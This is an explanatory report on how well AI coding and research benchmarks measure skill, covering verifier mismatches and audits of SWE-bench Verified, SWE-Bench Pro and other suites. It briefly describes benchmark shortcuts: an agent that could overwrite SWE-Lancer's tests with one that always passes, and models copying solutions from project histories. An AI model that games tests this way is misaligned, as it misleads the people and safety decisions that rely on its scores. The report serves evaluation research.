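# Validity of benchmarks as proxies for AI research and engineering skill: what task-level audits can establish

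## What a benchmark task contains and what its score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, scored by a common method, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many older benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, but benchmarks for software engineering and AI research require the system to produce something, such as a repaired program, a trained model, or a set of files in a certain state. The system being tested is an agent, meaning a language model with access to tools such as a command line. A verifier, usually a test script and sometimes a second language model, then determines whether the work counts as a success.

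Developers report these scores when they release new models, and some also use them in decisions about safety. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that accurate measurement matters for the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it tracks catastrophic risks from its models. It adds that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (the arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy) and affect research priorities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company was then using a software-repair benchmark as one of several measures for the "Medium" level of risk from model autonomy. Scores that are too low may hide a capability that calls for stronger safeguards, and inflated scores may be mistaken for progress.

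### The parts of a task

Harbor is a software framework for running agents on benchmark tasks. Harbor's *Tutorial* takes task authors through a small example about SSH keys, pairs of files, one private and one public, that let a user log in to a remote computer. Terminal-Bench's *Tutorial* contains an earlier version of the example and warns that it is simpler than a real task should be, which makes it easy to examine in parts.

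The two-sentence instruction requires the agent to generate a key pair with no password in two named files. The environment is a container, a small isolated computer system, with Ubuntu Linux and the standard SSH programs. The reference solution, the author's own answer, is a single command: `ssh-keygen -t rsa -f ~/.ssh/id_rsa -N ""`, where the empty quotation marks stand for an empty password. The resource budget allows the agent and the verifier 120 seconds each. Authors can also limit processors, memory and storage, as Harbor's *Task Structure* explains.

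The verifier is a short script with three tests. One checks that both files exist. Another checks that the file permissions let only the owner read the private key and let everyone read the public one. The last checks that the public key begins with "ssh-rsa" and has at least two parts. If all three pass, the script writes a 1 to a reward file. Otherwise it writes a 0.

Harbor's *Overview* describes a trial, which is one attempt by one agent. The environment starts, the agent works in it, the verifier runs, and the reward goes into an average over the whole benchmark. Harbor copies the tests into the container only after the agent has stopped, so that the agent cannot read them. This safeguard works only if task authors keep the tests out of the environment, and according to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, some authors using the older Terminal-Bench format copied them in by accident.

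Before release, the author runs the reference solution through the same process and expects a reward of 1. This check shows that one right answer passes, but not that wrong answers fail or that other right answers pass. The tests in the SSH example would accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. No test checks for a password, so a password-protected key pair would pass. An empty private-key file would also pass if the public-key file next to it contained "ssh-rsa" and any other word, given the right permissions. Either would be a false acceptance, in which the verifier passes work that does not meet the task's requirements.

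The opposite error, false rejection, is also possible. The instruction does not mention permissions, so an agent that made the public key readable only by its owner would fail despite having a working key pair. Few agents would have this problem, because the usual command sets the expected permissions automatically. The test script also downloads a tool from the internet first, and if the download fails, it writes a 0 regardless of what the agent did.

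The example shows how easily a verifier's reach (the share of the stated requirements on which its verdict depends) can fall short of the instruction, even when the reference solution passes. This gap should not count heavily against a teaching example, and according to the older tutorial, a real task would have further tests.

### The main families of benchmarks

Larger benchmarks have the same parts, but fill them in different ways.

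Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built *SWE-bench* (2023) from 2,294 problems that users and developers of 12 popular Python projects had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives the text of the report and the project's code, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. As OpenAI explains, the verifier combines two kinds of tests from the project's own history. Tests that failed before the developers' repair and passed after it check the repair itself, and tests that passed both before and after check that the agent has not broken anything else.

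Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as compiling code, training models or configuring systems. Version 2.0 has 89 hand-made tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes them as human-verified and covering fields from security to scientific computing.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on data science using 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. In the paper's experiments, an agent had up to 24 hours per competition. The headline score is the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal against the human competitors.

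RE-Bench (Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with human experts on open-ended optimisation problems from AI research and development.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. A language model grades each attempt against a rubric that one of that paper's authors helped write. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total.

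A percentage therefore means something different in each family. On SWE-bench, it is the share of problems the agent resolved completely. On MLE-bench, it is the share of competitions in which the agent earned a medal, which depends on how strong the human competitors were. On PaperBench, it is a weighted share of rubric items, so an agent can earn points for plausible code without replicating any results.

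### From a passed test to research skill

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and a reader concludes that the model behind it is fairly good at AI research and engineering. The reader has made three inferences, each of which can fail separately: from passed tests to solved tasks, from solved tasks to the ability to do similar tasks, and from that ability to skill in research and engineering.

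Passing the tests shows that an agent solved the task only if the verifier's verdict matches what the agent achieved. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this outcome validity in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Outcome validity often fails because the instruction and the verifier don't match. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) defines such mismatches to include verifiers that check unspecified behaviour and verifiers that reject solutions the instruction permits. In a simple case from *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), an agent told to configure a server to listen at 127.0.0.1:8080 wrote exactly that address, but failed because the verifier searched the file for a pattern that matched only the bare number 8080.

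OpenAI judged one SWE-bench task, on the software library scikit-learn, nearly impossible. The bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings, but the test required a warning message in an exact wording that the library's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see. The tests in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics processors, were instead too lenient. They varied the numbers in the input but never the shape or memory layout of the data. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of solutions and found that the benchmark had overstated the rate of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

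The effect of such errors on a total score depends on how good the agent is. Let *s* be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, *r* the share of its correct solutions that the verifier rejects, and *a* the share of its failed attempts that the verifier accepts. Then

score = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 20% of correct work and wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect work, so that *r* and *a* are both 0.2. An agent that solves half of the tasks scores 50%, which is correct even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, so a plausible total is poor evidence that the individual verdicts are right. An agent that solves 90% of the tasks scores only 74%, and one that solves 10% scores 26%, so the verifier shrinks an 80-point difference between them to 48 points. As agents improve, false rejections come to affect the score more than false acceptances. Real error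 rates probably vary between agents, because different agents produce different kinds of solution.

Inferring ability from solved tasks requires task validity, which Zhu and colleagues define as the condition that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the capability the task targets. The "only if" fails when an agent can pass by a shortcut. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the same file system on which the agent worked. The agent could overwrite files in the archive without knowing the password, so it could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any job. The "if" fails when a capable agent has no way to succeed. For example, 13 of the 46 problems in OSWorld's web browser section had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release.

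Prior exposure, or contamination, is a subtler threat. Models train on text from the internet, where the SWE-bench problems and their repairs are available. The verifier is right to accept a working repair that an agent reproduces from its training data, but the success is weak evidence that the agent can solve problems it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives growing contamination as a reason to abandon the checked subset of SWE-bench that the company had released.

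A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. When Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three harnesses, it won medals in 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% of the competitions. The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal 16.9% of the time with one attempt and 34.1% of the time with eight. Time limits can also affect scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a gap of 20 percentage points between harnesses running the newer GPT-5.4, which closed when the agents had more time. They conclude that the resource budget is part of the measurement and needs checking like the rest of the task. A claim that a model can do such tasks therefore applies to that model in a certain harness, with a certain budget and number of attempts.

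Inferring research and engineering skill from a benchmark score depends on construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines this as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon that the benchmark targets. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers faced the same difficulty with traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. In its broad sense, construct validity covers the whole chain of inference from task to skill, since a faulty verifier also weakens the evidence for any claim about skill. But sound tasks and verifiers are not enough, because a benchmark could have both and still omit most of what a researcher does.

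Such objections are common, although they often come from people introducing a competing benchmark. *FML-bench* (2025) argues that MLE-bench emphasises data pipelines, running experiments and submission format, possibly at the expense of core machine-learning understanding. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' real workflows, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine work. Chan and colleagues, however, chose MLE-bench's competitions to reflect the day-to-day skills of engineers at leading AI laboratories. Both sides base their arguments mainly on what the tasks contain.

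Some direct evidence comes from PaperBench, which has a cheaper variant that grades only an agent's code, without running it. Starace and colleagues found that o1's scores on this variant correlated only weakly with its scores on the full benchmark (a coefficient of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). If writing the code for a replication predicts a successful replication this loosely, then generalizing from coding tasks to research as a whole requires separate evidence.

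### How often benchmarks justify what they measure

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark developers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

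Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% concerned a contested notion, meaning one with several possible definitions or no clear definition. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its target, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

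These figures describe the field's practices and are not error rates, since a benchmark without a stated justification may still measure the right thing. A paper also counted as presenting evidence even if the evidence was thin. The answers required considerable judgment, and for 46 papers that two reviewers coded, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is also limited for the purposes of this report. Code generation accounted for 5.7% of the benchmarks, the review did not capture benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0 appeared after the period it covers. The review does establish that a reader cannot assume somebody has already made the case for a benchmark's validity.

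### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their definitions of outcome and task validity into a list of concrete checks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They based it on their own experience, earlier reports of faults, and a study of 17 benchmarks that major AI developers use or that had won academic awards.

The checks on tasks include whether the environment is clean at the start and frozen at release, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether a reference solution demonstrably works. Another recommendation is to examine odd results in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. The checks on outcomes depend on the grading method. If the verifier looks for a phrase in the agent's reply, the agent should not be able to pass by listing every possible answer. If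 a language model is the judge, there should be evidence of its accuracy. Further checks cover whether the developers report their benchmark's known weaknesses.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench and MLE-bench, and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. In one of the ten, τ-bench, an agent plays a customer-service representative. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, and it outscored an agent based on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues count this fault as a problem with both task validity and outcome validity, so the two categories sometimes overlap.

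The checklist also helped correct a scoring error in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. The benchmark had counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, whether or not the command had run. This inflated performance by 32.5%.

Zhu and colleagues selected benchmarks for popularity and for variety in what they test, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. A failed check also doesn't show how far off a score is. The faults in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, inflated results by between 1.4% and 5.2%, while the one in SWE-Lancer made it possible to get a full score without doing the work. A verdict on a whole benchmark also doesn't show which of its tasks are unsound, or how many.

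### Task-level audits

Answering that requires a task-level audit, which checks each task for defects in its instruction, environment, verifier or budget. In Buchanan and colleagues' version, the report on each task gives a defect label, the supporting evidence and, where one is available, a proposed repair. Their labels distinguish between mismatches of instruction and verifier, faults in the environment, and drift, in which something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, changes after the task is released.

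Auditors can compare a task's instruction with its tests, rerun the reference solution, or give the verifier work they already know is right or wrong. They can read agents' run logs and users' complaints, repair a task and score the agents again, or ask experts to review work that passed. To judge whether the tasks amount to research, they need evidence from outside the tasks, which they can get by comparing the tasks with what researchers do and by testing agents on whole projects.

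## Audits that compare each task with its verifier

In an inspection, an auditor reads a task's instruction and verifier and looks for mismatches between them. This requires only the task's own files, so an auditor can do it before any agent attempts the task. Software engineers used to do this reading by hand, but language models now do much of it, cheaply enough to cover tens of thousands of tasks. The results therefore depend partly on how often those models are wrong.

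### From two lists to a defect

The auditor lists everything the instruction requires, such as the behaviour of a function, the name of an output file or the format of a result. A second list covers everything the verifier checks, including the explicit tests and anything they depend on, such as the name of a function that the test script loads. The auditor then compares the lists to find any checks without a matching requirement, requirements without a matching check, and pairs that conflict.

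A check can be legitimate even if the instruction doesn't state the requirement, since no instruction can spell out everything. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) have their auditor classify each test requirement as stated in the instruction, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, the auditor must describe a reasonable, correct solution that would fail. One example comes from Django, a web framework. A user had reported that a date-selection tool crashed when given a very large year, but hadn't said what the tool should return instead. The test required the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the tool already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

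OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, using four categories of mismatch. One category is overly strict tests, which enforce implementation details that the instruction leaves open. In a SWE-bench task on the code-checking tool pylint, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the problem description. A working fix that uses any other name fails as soon as the test script starts.

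An underspecified instruction omits requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. One task is based on a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs. The tests cover all three, but the instruction describes only one. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested work, so incomplete solutions can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from the discussion software NodeBB. The task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

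A misleading instruction points the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. In OpenAI's example, the agent has to print a table of contents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces this example to the OpenLibrary project. The instruction specifies the format down to single characters, and its sample line begins with one space. The hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly fails.

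The names of these categories imply that a particular part of the task is at fault, but the choice of part can be arbitrary. An auditor could say that the pylint task has a strict test or that its instruction omits a function name, and either loosening the test or adding to the instruction would fix it. The last category has a similar problem. In a task on the software flipt, also from the LessWrong post, the tests require the operator "is not one of" to return "false" for a number that is not in the list. The instruction was right, and the error was in the developers' own test. Buchanan and colleagues, who audited Terminal-Bench, avoid assigning blame by using one label for any disagreement between instruction and verifier.

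The direction of the error matters more for interpreting a score. Low-coverage tests raise scores by accepting incorrect solutions, while the other categories mostly lower scores by rejecting correct ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers to each, and keeping 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

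OpenAI's auditors examined the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any reported fault. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws in the tests, the description or both. About 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for behaviour that the description did not mention, and 7 had other faults. In its summary, OpenAI attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct work, but only the first two groups, about 75 problems, clearly have such tests.

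Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If the engineers' verdicts are right, at least that share of the benchmark is flawed, since OpenAI did not review 362 of its tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* instead applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. That would be 297 flawed tasks, more than twice as many as OpenAI examined.

The 59.4% figure does not extend to the rest of the benchmark because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks on the basis that attempts at them had failed. Tests that reject correct work cause failures, so they should be more common among those tasks. Aggarwal and Hu found support for this when they used language models to check all 500 tasks for tests that require unstated details. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best published submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. Over the whole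 benchmark they flagged 23%, which is much closer to OpenAI's lower bound than to 59.4%.

Choosing tasks that o3 did not pass consistently also hides tests that are too lenient. If nearly any solution passes a test, o3 will pass it consistently, and the task will never enter the sample. OpenAI's audit is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench Verified understates some agents' abilities, but very little evidence about how often it overstates them.

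### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark as well and withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and agents' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Each flagged task then went through two reviews. In one, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated the task several times. They could read the surrounding code and run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task, and this review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. From these two figures, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the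 benchmark is broken.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts omit any defects the filter missed. If one in ten of those tasks were broken, the two figures would rise to about 33% and 40%. Screening may, however, have inflated the engineers' count, because they saw only flagged tasks and reviewers who expect a fault may be quicker to find one. OpenAI does not report adding any unflagged tasks as a control, but it tried to limit this bias by having the engineers form their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis.

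OpenAI also reports that when the agent review assigned a task to a category, such as overly strict tests, the engineers' labels matched 74% of the time. The Decoder presents this overlap as the share of cases on which the two reviews agreed, but it does not measure how often they agreed that a task was broken.

The totals limit how much the two reviews can have agreed. They found 200 and 249 broken tasks among the 286 flagged, so they must have agreed on at least 200 + 249 − 286 = 163 broken tasks and at most 200. Tasks that both reviews found broken therefore make up between 22% and 27% of the benchmark, and tasks that at least one found broken make up between 34% and 39%. The reviews agreed on whether a task was broken for between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks. The estimate of about 30% is a compromise between two standards of judgment and has no margin of error.

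Part of the gap comes from lenient tests. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, low coverage was the engineers' most common label, while the agent review gave that label to 4.1%. Lenient tests are harder to notice because the auditor has to think of a missing test. A filter that relies partly on failed attempts is also likely to miss them, since they produce few failures.

Random sampling avoids the problems of a filter and includes easy tasks as well as hard ones. The LessWrong post, written the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, describes an audit of 100 randomly drawn tasks, with much of the analysis done by the language model Claude. It reports that lenient tests were the most common fault. A sample of this size can estimate a rate near 30% to within about nine percentage points. But the audit relied on one person working with one model, so it is better evidence that lenient tests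 are widespread than of exactly how many there are.

The benchmark's makers later reviewed it themselves. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. That figure includes every task they changed, and many of the changes were small. In 223 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for instance so that a script ran only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. They reworded another 15 instructions without fixing any defect.

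Their categories allow a rough comparison with OpenAI's. The main fault was an unstated requirement in 141 tasks, insufficient tests in 34 and a contradiction in 15. These 190 tasks are 26% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's lower figure. The match is only approximate, because many of the 141 needed just a short addition to the instruction, and capable agents may have been solving some of them already. Dan and colleagues also knew of OpenAI's audit. Still, the makers of a benchmark have little reason to exaggerate its faults, and the faults they reported were similar in kind and scale to those OpenAI found.

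### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI sells models that are scored on these benchmarks, so it benefits if people blame faulty tasks for its models' failures. The Decoder pointed out in February that a contaminated benchmark can also make rivals look better, especially developers of open-source models. Its July article gives a more specific reason for suspicion. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in a coding agent index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. The firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, and the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76.

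OpenAI's February sample also favoured its own model, because an audit of o3's failures finds the tasks that were unfair to o3 but misses any that were unfair only to other companies' models.

However, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, and it had to retract its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro. Anyone can also check its examples, because the tasks are public. OpenAI's interest in the outcome is a good reason to want outside replication, and the makers' review provides some for SWE-Bench Pro. For SWE-bench Verified, most of the outside evidence comes from language models.

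### Auto Benchmark Audit

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a system built to inspect many benchmarks in the same way. One agent downloads the benchmark and indexes each task's files, including the instruction, environment, tests and reference solution. A second agent reads these files and looks for faults in the instruction, the environment and the evaluation. For each fault, it must cite a file as evidence, explain how the fault could distort a result and propose a repair.

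The auditing agent rates severity by judging whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instruction, could reliably produce work that the tests accept. If they could, the score is 0, so a task that is difficult but clear scores 0. A gap that a competent developer could bridge with some research scores 1 (a minor issue), and one that no amount of expertise could make up for scores 2 (a major issue). Tests that are too lenient can also count as a major issue, even though they make a task easier to pass.

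Wang and colleagues ran the system with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks included some that at least two of five leading developers had cited in recent model releases, and others from a 2025 machine-learning conference. The system flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in a further 15.1%. It flagged major issues in 14.1% of tasks from coding benchmarks and 42.2% of tasks from safety and alignment benchmarks.

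The overall figure is not a reliable estimate for any particular benchmark. For most of the larger benchmarks, Wang and colleagues audited only a sample, usually of 100 to 500 tasks, so the average depends on which benchmarks they included and how many tasks they took from each. Rates also varied widely among benchmarks of machine-learning research and engineering. The system reported major issues in 14 of 200 tasks from ResearchCodeBench, 9 of 200 from MLR-Bench, 47 of 200 from MLE-Dojo and 3 of the 8 in MLRC-Bench.

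Wang and colleagues measured precision, the share of reported faults that are real, by checking 56 of the major issues by hand. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Because the sample is small, the true rate of full confirmation could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%. The 56 issues came from 12 leading benchmarks, so precision on the other 156 benchmarks is unknown.

Measuring an audit's recall, the share of real faults it finds, requires a list of faults from another source. In one such check, the system recovered 14 of 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently proposed to fix, or 17 counting partial matches. There it could also read records of agents' runs, which reveal faults that the task files alone do not. Wang and colleagues audited some benchmarks both with and without run records. With the files alone, the system caught on average only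 53% of the major issues it reported when it also had the records. They regard this as support for the cheaper, files-only method, but it also means that the method missed nearly half of those issues or rated them lower.

The results for SWE-bench Verified call for similar caution. In a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the size of the Verified subset, the inspection of files found major issues in 21 tasks and minor ones in 36. That total of 57 is well below the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found in little more than a quarter of the set. The gap is probably partly due to faults the system missed and partly due to the engineers' stricter standard. The system did rate both of OpenAI's published examples, the pylint and SymPy tasks, as having major issues.

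### BenchGuard

A second system, BenchGuard, concentrates on benchmarks of scientific data analysis. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a language model the instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings. The model works out what the task requires, then checks whether the reference solution does it and whether the script measures it. It also looks for gaps in the instruction and problems in the environment, and merges findings that a single repair would resolve. The model does all this in a single call, while ordinary software runs some simple checks.

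Tu and colleagues tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, whose 102 tasks had already been reviewed by its creators and nine subject experts. The creators confirmed 12 defects that the audit found. One instruction named a data file on heart recordings, but the reference solution used a different file. Another required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the evaluation script searched for the drugs' ordinary names.

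The best single model found 10 of the 12 defects from the task files alone. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not measure recall. The 12 defects came from their own audit, so a fault that every model missed would not be among them.

BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a fairer test. Experts working independently had reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues broke these revisions down into 24 issues. At least one of five models exactly identified 20 of them (83.3%, the figure in the paper's summary). The best single model identified 13 (54.2%). Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost less than $15 but produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or unrelated to the experts' revisions.

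A human review is an imperfect standard for judging an automated one, because a finding outside the experts' list could be a false alarm or a fault that the experts missed. Tu and colleagues therefore don't claim to have measured precision. They sorted through the 272 unmatched findings in less than an hour and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies. Removing duplicates left five groups of problems. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not recorded it. The experts had also added a formatting rule to a question whose grader already accepted either format.

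### Correcting a count for the auditor's errors

If an auditor's error rates are known, a reader can estimate how many tasks are really defective. Let *p* be the true share of defective tasks, *R* the auditor's recall, and *F* the share of sound tasks that it wrongly flags. The share of tasks that it flags will be

*f* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*, so that *p* = (*f* − *F*)/(*R* − *F*).

Aggarwal and Hu measured both error rates by testing their auditor on tasks already classified as bad or good on earlier evidence. Human reviewers had rejected or repaired the bad tasks because their tests were too strict. The good tasks had satisfied all three of OpenAI's original reviewers, and at least 90% of the leading agents had solved them, with varied solutions. The auditor consisted of two language models from different companies and flagged a task only if both models did. It flagged 100 of the 112 bad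 tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 good ones (4%).

These rates imply that about 22.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks have overly strict tests, given that the auditor flagged 23.4% of them. The false-flag rate comes from only 94 tasks, and its uncertainty puts the estimate between roughly 17% and 25%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the good tasks were unusually clear cases. An auditor that rarely flags a task everyone can solve may make more mistakes on hard or ambiguous tasks, where its verdict matters most.

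The measured rates also depend on how the auditor works. One of the two models, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged 18% of the good tasks when it judged alone. In a separate set of 138 tasks, rerunning the same instructions changed the verdict on 6, and replacing the detailed instructions with a single paragraph reduced recall from 81% to 72%.

An audit's recall can be greatly overstated if it gets credit for flagging a faulty task for the wrong reason. A faulty task may also contain harmless oddities, and an auditor that flags only one of those has missed the defect. Aggarwal and Hu cite Task Verification Bench, a test of auditors in which counting such flags as correct overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points.

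### Why audits of the same tasks disagree

Multiple audits of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks show how much the results depend on what each audit measures. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), another audit of these tasks, used a language model to score the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100. Tasks that scored below 80 did not qualify.

| Audit | What the count includes | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
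| Wang and colleagues | Major issues that a language model found in the task files | 85 | 12% |
| OpenAI, agent-assisted review | Broken tasks among the 286 that a filter flagged | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks among the same 286 | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that demand unstated details, according to two language models | 258 | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Tests with a quality score below 80 | 270 | 37% |
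| Dan and colleagues | Any repair specific to the task, or its removal | 480 | 66% |

Much of this spread comes from different views of what an agent should be able to work out for itself. OpenAI's investigating agents could read the project's code, so they could excuse a missing detail if the code made it clear. Wang and colleagues rate a gap as minor if a developer could close it with some research, and counting the 142 tasks with only minor issues would raise their total from 12% to 31%. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) defines a task as underspecified if necessary information appears only in the reference solution or the tests.

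None of these standards is simply correct. Real developers look things up in existing code, and an instruction that spelled out every convention would no longer test that skill. But when several conventions would be reasonable, a test that accepts only one partly measures luck. An audit's defect rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the audit states which unstated requirements it counts as defects.

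Comparisons between benchmarks are more informative when the auditor and the standard stay the same. *SWEPatchTest* used a threshold of 80 throughout and kept 63% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, 93% of those in SWE-bench Multilingual and 97% of those in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. A different threshold would change these numbers, but the large gap suggests that SWE-Bench Pro's tests are worse than the others, at least according to that model's scores.

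### Faults in the audits themselves

An audit's own software can also go wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines this problem in perturbation tests, which edit a benchmark's questions and check whether scores change when they should. Scores should stay the same when only a question's format changes, but should usually change when its meaning is reversed. Li and colleagues ran such tests on five safety benchmarks with two small language models and recorded their own mistakes. They describe five types of failure that a reader could not detect from the published numbers.

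In one evaluation, edits of one type never reached the model on two benchmarks because the program that built the questions ignored the field they changed. The steady scores would have looked like evidence of a robust benchmark. In another evaluation, the program that extracted answers from the model's replies could read only 44% of them in one case, and it marked the rest wrong.

The third type is scoring that departs from the benchmark's intended method. Li and colleagues introduced one such fault while repairing an earlier one, and noticed it only when they examined the raw outputs. The fourth is a statistical error, in which analyzing each original question separately from its edited version overstates the uncertainty. The last is a measure that doesn't suit the benchmark. Li and colleagues gave a model high marks when reversing a question's meaning changed its answer, but on a test of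 social bias, a fair model should often give the same answer to both versions.

Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to perturbation tests. Edits that have no effect and mismatched pairs of questions cannot occur when an auditor only reads a task. Unreadable answers and unfaithful scoring can still occur if the auditor is a language model, because a program has to extract the model's verdict and the model has to judge the tests that count towards the score. Aggarwal and Hu guard against both problems by requiring verdicts in a fixed format and listing the graded tests by name. In Auto Benchmark Audit, the agent that collects the files could pick an outdated set of tests, and the auditor would then report mismatches in a version of the task that nobody runs.

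A single count of broken tasks combines defects that raise scores with defects that lower them, so it doesn't show whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low, or by how much. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, records whether each fault is present and separately estimates its effect on the score, but only where a meaningful comparison is possible.

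Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone treats its result as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed, and none could have, because they had not yet implemented two of the checks. Their study shows that these failures happen in one group's software but doesn't estimate how common they are. The advice to examine raw outputs item by item applies equally to inspections, where it means checking a sample of the auditor's findings against the task files, as Wang and colleagues did with their 56.

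Even a careful reader of those files can only predict how the verifier would treat a solution nobody has submitted. *Veritas* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a finding as confirmed only after a counterexample has been run against the real verifier.

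## Testing verifiers with known right and wrong answers

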